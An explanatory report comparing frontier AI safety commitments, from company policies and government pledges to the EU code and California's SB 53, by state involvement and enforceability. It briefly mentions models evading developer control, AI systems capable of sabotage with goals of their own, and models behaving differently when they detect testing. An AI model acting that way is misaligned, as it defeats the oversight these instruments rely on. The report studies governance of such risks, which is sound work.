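# Frontier AI safety commitments graded by state involvement, and which grades constrain developers

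## What frontier developers have promised and how state involvement can be graded

Frontier AI safety commitments are promises and legal duties of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Under them, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and takes precautions when it finds any. Several companies began publishing such promises in 2023. Governments then asked for pledges, the European Union backed a code of practice, and California and New York passed statutes. In June 2026 the US government used export controls against two models. The state's role in these instruments ranges from none to a veto, and people who study them disagree about which ones change what a company does.

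### Frontier developers and catastrophic risk

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at the leading edge of capability. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early definition of frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from broad data and adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They chose "could" because many precautions have to come before anyone knows what a model can do. They conceded that the definition was too loose for a regulator to apply.

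SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, which a company can check for itself. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large" one, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Computing power is only a stand-in for capability. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that better data and algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance, and California's Department of Technology must reconsider the definitions every year. The European Union sets a lower threshold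 and can designate smaller models directly, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI instruments.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in the American statutes. In SB 53 it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of three forms:

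- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A model that discriminates against job applicants therefore falls outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, however many people it affects. The European rules cover a wider range of outcomes, which CSIS says include disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. A company can therefore truthfully report that it has dealt with catastrophic risk as California defines it and still have more to do under the European rules.

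### How a safety framework works

Most of these instruments center on the safety framework, a document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its core is a commitment to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability threshold, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an if-then commitment. Responsible scaling policies are one kind of safety framework.

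Under a hypothetical company's framework, a model crosses the biology threshold if novices using it can correctly plan at least twice as many steps of growing a dangerous virus as novices who have only a search engine. When the company tests its new model, novices using it get 18 of 30 steps right and those with only a search engine get 8. The ratio is 2.25, so the model crosses the threshold. Before release, the framework now requires the company to add a filter that blocks answers on such topics and to tighten security around the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run it. The work takes a month and costs the company $30 million in lost sales.

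Real frameworks follow this pattern, but Bengio and colleagues found that companies differ in how they define thresholds, how often they test, how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold, and how drastic the promised response is. Most frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, and few go much beyond that. Unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, developers typically put no number on the probability of harm they will accept. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each, which weakens the testing step. Still, in 2025 several developers announced that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out its having crossed a threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution.

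However, the invented company has an easier option. On the evening after the test, it could change "twice" to "three times" in its framework and release the model the next morning. Whether anyone could stop it, or would find out, depends on where the framework falls between private promise and public law.

### Older classifications of self-regulation

*Decentring Regulation* (Black, 2001) restates four types of self-regulation, classified by government's relationship to the group regulating itself, that the legal scholar Julia Black first set out in 1996. In *voluntary* self-regulation, government has no direct or indirect involvement. In *coerced* self-regulation, an industry writes and imposes its own rules, but only in response to the threat of a statute. In *sanctioned* self-regulation, the group writes rules and government approves them. In *mandated* self-regulation, government requires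 or designates a group to write and enforce norms within a framework set by government.

Black's scheme fits frontier AI imperfectly. It concerns collective bodies such as trade associations, whereas each frontier developer writes its own safety framework. The coerced type is a more serious problem because it depends on motive, and a company could publish the same framework out of conviction or to keep a bill from passing. It is therefore better to treat regulatory threat, the prospect that binding rules will follow if voluntary ones fail, as a pressure that can act on a company under almost any instrument, rather than as a type of instrument.

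Bartle and Vass, writing in 2005, ordered schemes by the role of public authority and law, which an outsider can observe. McEntaggart, Etienne and Uddin (2019), in *Designing Self- and Co-Regulation Initiatives*, a literature review for the British government, reproduce their five categories. From the strongest state role to the weakest, they are:

- *Co-operative*: regulator and industry work together on running statutory regulation.
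- *Delegated*: a public authority hands statutory powers to an industry or professional body.
- *Devolved*: parliament gives such powers to a self-regulatory scheme.
- *Facilitated*: the state explicitly encourages or endorses a scheme that lacks the full force of statute.
- *Tacit*: the scheme has no statutory backing, and public authorities have little explicit role.

The categories with less state involvement fit frontier AI well. A company's own policy is tacit self-regulation, and a pledge that a government solicits is facilitated self-regulation. The delegated and devolved categories presuppose a body like Britain's General Medical Council, which doctors help to run and which sets standards for doctors, and frontier AI has no such body. Neither classification covers standards set by the state itself, because the industry is then no longer regulating itself.

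Anderljung and colleagues supplied that missing end. Their options for enforcing safety standards ran from self-regulation and certification, through a supervisory authority that could punish non-compliance, to requiring a licence to deploy or even develop a model. They thought self-regulation alone was unlikely to be enough. But three steps are too few to grade what governments have done since 2023, much of which falls between a purely private promise and a regulator with its own standards.

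### Six questions and five levels

Commitments can be graded more finely by asking who writes the rule, who can change it, who checks whether the company complies, who can punish a breach and how heavily, and whether anyone outside the company can stop a release. For the invented company, the answers determine whether it may rewrite its threshold overnight, whether anybody would notice, what penalty it would face, and whether the model would be released in the meantime. The existing instruments fall into five levels of state involvement based on these answers.

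| Level | Who writes the rule | Who can change it | Who checks | Who can punish | Size of penalty | Can an outsider stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | The company alone | The company, or an evaluator it picks | Nobody, under the policy itself | None | No |
| Pledge to government | Government and companies, by negotiation | Both, though a company can walk away | Usually nobody with legal access | Nobody, under the pledge itself | None in law | No |
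| Government-backed code | Experts or officials, with industry taking part | The public body behind the code | The regulator for the underlying law | That regulator | Whatever the underlying law allows | Only if the underlying law says so |
| Duty to publish and follow | The legislature writes the duty, the company most of the content | The legislature for the duty, the company for the content | State officials, largely from what the company reports | State officials | An amount in the statute | Not under the duty itself |
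| State approval | The state | The state | The state | The state | Loss of the release, sometimes fines too | Yes |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a company policy. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are a pledge to government. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a government-backed code, and SB 53 falls under the duty to publish and follow. The state approval level covers any legal power to set the safety standard or to block, delay or withdraw a model. It includes the export-control directive of June 12, 2026, which CSIS describes as blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

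Each instrument is assigned its own level, and a single law can contain instruments at different levels. For example, a law may offer a code as an easy way to comply but reserve the power to pull a model from the market. One document can also serve at several levels. A company that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and is now required to publish one in California, may try to satisfy both with a document it wrote for its own purposes.

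Some placements are arguable. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applied the same six questions from political theory to six AI governance arrangements, ranging from sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of AI laboratories, and warned that another analyst could reasonably rate the borderline cases differently. Deciding who holds a power takes less judgement than deciding, as Rost did, whether an arrangement is legitimate, but it still takes some.

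### Legal form and strength of enforcement

The five levels rank the state's formal role, and a commitment at a lower level can be more expensive to break than one at a higher level. Suppose a statute sets a fine of $2 million for departing from a published framework, and officials detect one breach in ten. By skipping its month of delay, the invented company saves $30 million and faces an expected fine of $200,000. Now suppose the company has instead signed a code, which ranks lower on the scale of state involvement. The law behind the code allows a fine of $500 million, and the regulator's staff read test records and catch one breach in two. The expected fine is then $250 million.

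The sum is crude, because a real company would also count lawsuits, departing staff, nervous customers and the chance of harsher rules later. But it shows why a document's title is a poor guide to how much it constrains a company. Black wrote that formal legal authority plays an "ambiguous role" in how regulation happens in practice, and cited a Canadian government manual in which "voluntary codes" could be voluntary or mandatory.

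### What it means to constrain a developer

An instrument constrains a developer when it makes the developer do something burdensome that it would not otherwise have done. It is hard to establish what the developer would otherwise have done. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, so a company has strong reason to guard the weights whether or not it has promised to. If it promises to guard them and then does, it has complied, but the promise may not have affected its behavior.

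Legislation raises the same problem. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily as an industry best practice, though the legislature judged some of their reporting inadequate. CSIS observed a wider pattern in American states, where the most demanding bills failed and the ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A company could comply fully with such a law from the first day without changing much. The law might still constrain the company two years later, when a competitor is ahead and the company would like to drop the practice but no longer can. The law's effect should be measured against what the company would do at that point without it, which may differ greatly from what the company did before the law passed.

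A commitment can also constrain a company that breaks it. If a company promises ten tests and runs six, but would have run only two without the promise, the promise led to four more tests. And if a company wrote its policy to keep a bill from passing, whatever the policy achieves is at least partly due to the bill.

Nobody can observe how a company would have behaved without a rule, so the rule's effect has to be inferred from indirect evidence. Legal and policy texts establish who holds which power and what a company may do without breaking its word, but they don't show how companies behave. Theories of regulation predict when a company will give way, which suggests where to look. Studies that score companies against their commitments measure compliance, but they depend on what companies disclose. Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments were still limited, partly because most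 frameworks were recent and no standard external audit existed. Stronger evidence comes from what a company does when keeping a promise would mean losing a launch or a contract, because its choice shows whether the commitment binds it or merely describes its plans. Such cases are rare, though, and usually have more than one explanation.

Older industries offer larger samples and sometimes a comparison group. McEntaggart and colleagues reviewed about 100 sources on self-regulation and co-regulation and ranked the research methods. Interviews and surveys record firms' stated motives, which may not match what they do. Comparisons between countries show how results vary with design. Quantitative studies of outcomes across firms gave the most robust evidence, but only one study in the review had an experimental design. McEntaggart and colleagues cautioned that success probably depends on the sector,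 which matters for frontier AI because it has a handful of leading firms and a product that changes within months. Histories of industries that moved from one level of state involvement to another show the order of events, including whether voluntary rules delayed a statute or helped prepare for it.

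## Company policies and pledges to governments: what their texts bind anyone to

Some of the most detailed commitments have the least state involvement. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, after the evaluation organization METR proposed the idea earlier that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with one. Three of them train many of the leading models, and their current texts are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026).

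Anthropic and OpenAI keep these policies separate from the documents they write for regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, which OpenAI noted also includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and the company addresses SB 53's narrower definition in separate compliance documents. A promise made only in the voluntary document therefore probably remains a company policy, even when the company is subject to a statute.

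### What triggers action

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. In each category, a model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and the "Critical" level if it could open new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A level can be triggered without proof that the model has the capability. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities after testing Astra, a forthcoming model.

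Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds safeguards. Anthropic has four thresholds. The first covers help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers help with novel ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage if they had goals of their own. The fourth covers automated research and development.

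Anthropic has defined the fourth threshold with unusual care, but the definition still leaves a great deal to judgment. The company can find the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also find the threshold met if it has reason to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research. In that case, the trend must also look likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or ninefold combined, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

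Four months later the company found that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disclosed the finding on November 10 in an amended prospectus for its share offering, and based it on what it expected from future models. In the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, the company judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

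Outsiders can read the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had extensive non-public data, and someone trying to prove in court that a company had ignored its own trigger would probably start with much less.

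### What the companies promise to do

For each threshold, Anthropic's policy lists the safeguards the company plans for itself and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The two lists are similar for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, including filters that block dangerous exchanges, and expects to meet the industry standard continuously. The lists differ more for novel weapons. The company plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers. It recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not get serious help from the model or steal it, which would probably require security near the fourth of five levels devised by the research organization RAND. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to the industry recommendations "unilaterally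 and unconditionally."

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced an earlier commitment, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

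The current policy contains two narrower promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic concludes have crossed the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

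Neither promise covers the case of a close rival with weak safeguards, because Anthropic would not be safely ahead and its competitors would not all be careful. The company gives roughly this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, and considers it likely enough to prepare for. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the two promises do not cover, which commits it to considering a pause but not to pausing.

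OpenAI's framework appears stricter in its wording, but it has an exception for competition. A model with High capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. If OpenAI confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

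Much then depends on the word "sufficiently." In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI said it had strengthened the requirements for sufficiently minimizing risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that otherwise found the new structure more sensible, argues that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify what level of assurance the company must reach, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment." This matters for enforcement because a company can hardly breach the standard when it alone decides what is sufficient.

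In its February 2025 framework update, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it would "aim" to share information with appropriate government authorities if it assessed that a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety, where sharing would facilitate the development of safe AI. The company decides whether the risk exists, whether it is material, which authorities are appropriate and whether telling them would help. Even if it decides that every condition is met, the text commits it only to aim to share the information.

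### Who decides, and who checks

Insiders make the decision at all three companies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind added a governance section in version 3.1 of its framework. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update,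 the new section contains little detail, and the company still mostly judges for itself, with few outsiders able to hold it to account.

Anthropic has the most developed provisions for outside checking. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and, about once a year, to commission a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That review does not assess whether the resulting decisions were good. A full external review of a Risk Report is mandatory only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The trust can also request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewer.

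The November finding was that Anthropic had met the automated-research threshold as a company, but Anthropic did not consider its newest released model to have met it. The policy requires external review only once a model crosses the threshold. On a literal reading, the company could therefore announce that it had reached its most serious threshold without triggering the review.

METR reviewed the August report anyway, with high access. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on redacted material. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as a voluntary and unilateral commitment, and counts the company's voluntary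 actions as first steps that it hopes to "formalize over time."

### How a company changes its own policy

Under Anthropic's amendment clause, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the trust. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect and log the differences. It doesn't have to give anyone advance notice, and the trust can't veto the change. The hypothetical company that raised its biology threshold overnight could have done so under this clause if its board had met that evening to approve the change.

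Anthropic's online log (Anthropic, 2026) and the policy's own changelog together list nine versions since 2023, five of them between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Some changes tightened the policy, such as the April 2026 amendment that gave the trust its powers to request reviews and approve reviewers. Others loosened it. Anthropic used to have to show completely unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, but since July it has had to show them to at least 200 employees. An amendment can also follow a breach. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months itself, arguing, plausibly, that rushed tests were worse tests.

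OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the company's leadership decides on them. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its own framework since May 2024, the latest without a press release. In the February 2025 version, it warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Frequent revision is not evidence of bad faith, because tests go out of date within months and a policy that nobody could amend would soon require the wrong things. But the texts let the company decide whether a change corrects the policy or backs away from a commitment. The main protection they offer is publicity. Anthropic, at least, must disclose its changes, so employees, journalists and customers can object.

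### Three pledges to governments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the first major pledge at the White House in July 2023. It has eight parts:

- test models internally and externally before release
- work toward sharing information on risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights
- encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- help users recognize AI-generated audio and images
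- publish reports on what models can do and where they fail
- give priority to research on the risks AI poses to society
- build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges

An outsider could check a few of these commitments, such as whether a company published a report with a new model. Others describe effort, and it is hard to imagine what would count as a breach of the last one. It is also unclear which models the pledge covers. Where it refers to particular models, it means only those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier," with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" means July 2023, those commitments cover nearly every later flagship model, but if the frontier moves, they don't cover a new model that trails the leader. The companies intended the pledge to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, but the text doesn't say who decides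 when that has happened.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, included a promise that was easier to verify. Sixteen companies, including developers from China and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each had to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below the thresholds, which is the strongest promise in any of the three pledges.

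However, the companies choose the thresholds, and the Seoul text lets them change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly. Anthropic's present policy is in some tension with that text, which has no exception for a company with careless rivals, because Anthropic now declines to commit to its own industry-wide standards unless others meet them too. Anthropic could reply that those standards are recommendations, not its thresholds of intolerable risk, and that it publicly explained the change, as the Seoul text requires. No government is responsible for judging whether that reply is adequate.

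The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 29, 2026, is the latest pledge. ("Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain.) The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which some accounts list under its parent company, SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

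1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that fixes happen.

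This resembles how listed companies control their accounts, with an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee above both. But a financial auditor tests the accounts against detailed standards that the company did not write, and the Accord had no such standards when the companies signed it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, views the same feature more favorably and considers the Accord in many ways a positive step toward a self-regulatory standard.

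The Accord is voluntary. It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) noted, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to Mascellino, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

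### The general law behind a voluntary promise

A company that misdescribes its safety practices can break the law even if the promise itself carries no penalty. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and only the Federal Trade Commission can sue under it. Under its 1983 policy, the Commission must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and that it was material, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices or conduct. The Commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It also presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, which would help it in a case about a safety framework.

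The first sanction is often only an order to stop, but a company that breaks the order may face a large penalty. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order from that settlement.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's attorney general can win a deception case by showing that members of the public were likely to be deceived, and can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts can count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties under this law and the state's false advertising law against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

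Suing is harder for private plaintiffs. Since a 2004 ballot measure, they must have lost money or property because of the practice, and in a deception case they generally have to show that they relied on the statement. Someone harmed when a stranger uses an AI model in a cyberattack has probably never read the developer's safety framework or bought anything because of it.

The closest precedent is a lawsuit against Nike. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued the company, alleging that its press releases and letters made false statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that the statements were contributions to a public debate. In 2002 California's Supreme Court held that they were commercial speech, to which the state's deception laws could apply. The parties settled the next year for $1.5 million, before any court had decided whether Nike misled anyone.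 California's deception laws can therefore apply to a company's public claims about its own ethics. But Kasky sued on behalf of the public without claiming a loss of his own, and the 2004 measure barred such suits.

Investors have separate rights. A shareholder who sues for fraud under the federal Rule 10b-5 must prove a materially false or misleading statement, intent or recklessness, reliance, and a loss that the falsehood caused. Section 11 of the Securities Act requires less proof when the statement is in the registration document for a share offering, which includes the prospectus. Buyers who can trace their shares to that offering can sue over a material untruth without proving intent, and the statutory protection for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic's account of its research threshold now appears in a prospectus. Its determination is partly an opinion about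 the future, but in *Omnicare* (2015) the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can create liability if the company omits facts about the basis for the opinion and the omission makes it misleading. Damages depend on the fall in the share price, however, so this law protects the public only indirectly.

Vague wording weakens all of these claims because the plaintiff needs a statement that can be false. Hewlett-Packard shareholders sued after the company's chief executive resigned over violations of its ethics code. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2017, reasoning that such a code is inherently aspirational and that publicizing it did not amount to a claim that everyone complied. Companies could defend much of the language in their policies the same way. Anthropic, for example, says it will "strive to avoid" weakening its roadmap goals just because it cannot meet them,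 and calls them public goals rather than hard commitments. By contrast, its promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months is specific enough to check against the publication dates.

Conditions make a broken promise harder to prove. To show that Anthropic broke its promise to delay while in the lead, a plaintiff would have to prove that the company had clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models. Anthropic would hold most of the relevant documents, and its policy explicitly allows it to use its best judgment where information is lacking.

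The power to amend is an even better defense. If the invented company releases the model without the promised filter and leaves its biology threshold unchanged, its published framework is false and a regulator has a case. If it changes "twice" to "three times" and publishes the change before the release, the framework is accurate. Customers who relied on the old version might still complain, but deception law mostly punishes a mismatch between words and conduct, which a company can remove by changing either. Deception law also gives lawyers a reason to recommend softer wording from the start.

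The table applies the six questions to the texts themselves, leaving aside these general laws.

| Instrument | Who writes the rule | Who can change it | Who checks | Who can punish | Size of penalty | Can an outsider stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Its board, after consulting the trust | Staff, plus outside reviewers whom Anthropic selects | Nobody | None | No |
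| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | OpenAI's leadership | The internal Safety Advisory Group, with board oversight | Nobody | None | No |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Mainly internal governance bodies | Nobody | None | No |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | The White House and the companies | No procedure; meant to last until regulation covers the same issues | Nobody named | Nobody | None | No |
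| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Governments and the companies | Each company can change its approach if it explains why | The public, from what companies publish | Nobody | None | No |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The White House and the companies | No procedure known; may later become law | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | Nobody | None | No |

The last three columns are identical because no one outside the companies can enforce any of these texts as written. Whether a promise is enforceable does not settle whether a developer will keep it.

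## Codes and statutes with penalties behind them: what their texts allow

The European Union, California and New York can fine developers for breaking some of the promises that companies also make voluntarily, and China and the United States have legal powers to keep a model off the market. How tightly these texts bind a developer depends mostly on who sets the safety rule and whether the company can change it just before a release.

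### How the EU's AI Act covers frontier models

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Among general-purpose models, it reserves the heaviest duties for those with "systemic risk," meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society that arises from the abilities of the most advanced models. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate other models with equivalent abilities or impact.

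The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed these duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the scope narrow. Their statement is reprinted with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial copy of the text.

Suppose the invented company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, enough to bring its model under both European and Californian law. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the European threshold, so the notice may arrive before training ends. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept this argument.

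*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, gives the company four duties. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It must also protect the model and its hardware against attack. The article doesn't specify how dangerous a model has to be before the company must hold it back.

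### What signatories of the EU code agree to do

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns those four duties into procedures. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Only its Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk, and the other two cover transparency and copyright.

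A signatory to the safety chapter writes a framework with measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company chooses the tiers, but it must justify them and leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards fail. It may develop, market or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable under its own criteria. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risk.

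Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rule has no exception for a company with careless rivals. A company could try to write one into its acceptance criteria, but would then have to defend that choice to a regulator.

The AI Office learns about each model mainly from a Model Report. In it, the company explains why it considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report also includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation to help officials judge what it measured. The company must submit the report by the time it releases the model, without redactions unless national security law requires them, but it doesn't need the AI Office's approval for the release. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit a shorter interim report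 by the time of release and the full one up to 15 business days later.

Signatories must also usually give independent evaluators free access to released models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The theft of a model's weights counts as a serious breach even if nobody has yet misused them.

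### What a company gains by signing

A company can rely on the code to show that it complies with Article 55 until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard prepared at the Commission's request. Only the harmonised standard carries a legal presumption of conformity, so a company could in principle follow the code and still lose a dispute over whether it had met the Act's requirements.

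The advantages of signing are mostly practical. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the AI Office focuses on whether signatories follow the code, and it promised to treat those that needed time to implement everything as acting in good faith. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, for instance with a gap analysis comparing its measures with the code's, so the code serves as a benchmark for non-signatories too. Such a company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

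*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either. Companies that have not signed are still subject to Article 55 if they place a qualifying model on the European market.

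A signatory can withdraw from the code at any time. The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years and can propose updates, but each company decides whether to sign the new version. On paper, the code is almost as easy to leave as a pledge to government, but a company that leaves must still meet the Act's duties under the same regulator.

### What the AI Office can do since August 2, 2026

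The duties have applied since August 2, 2025 to models placed on the market from that date, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law amending the Act, postponed other parts of it but did not change these dates.

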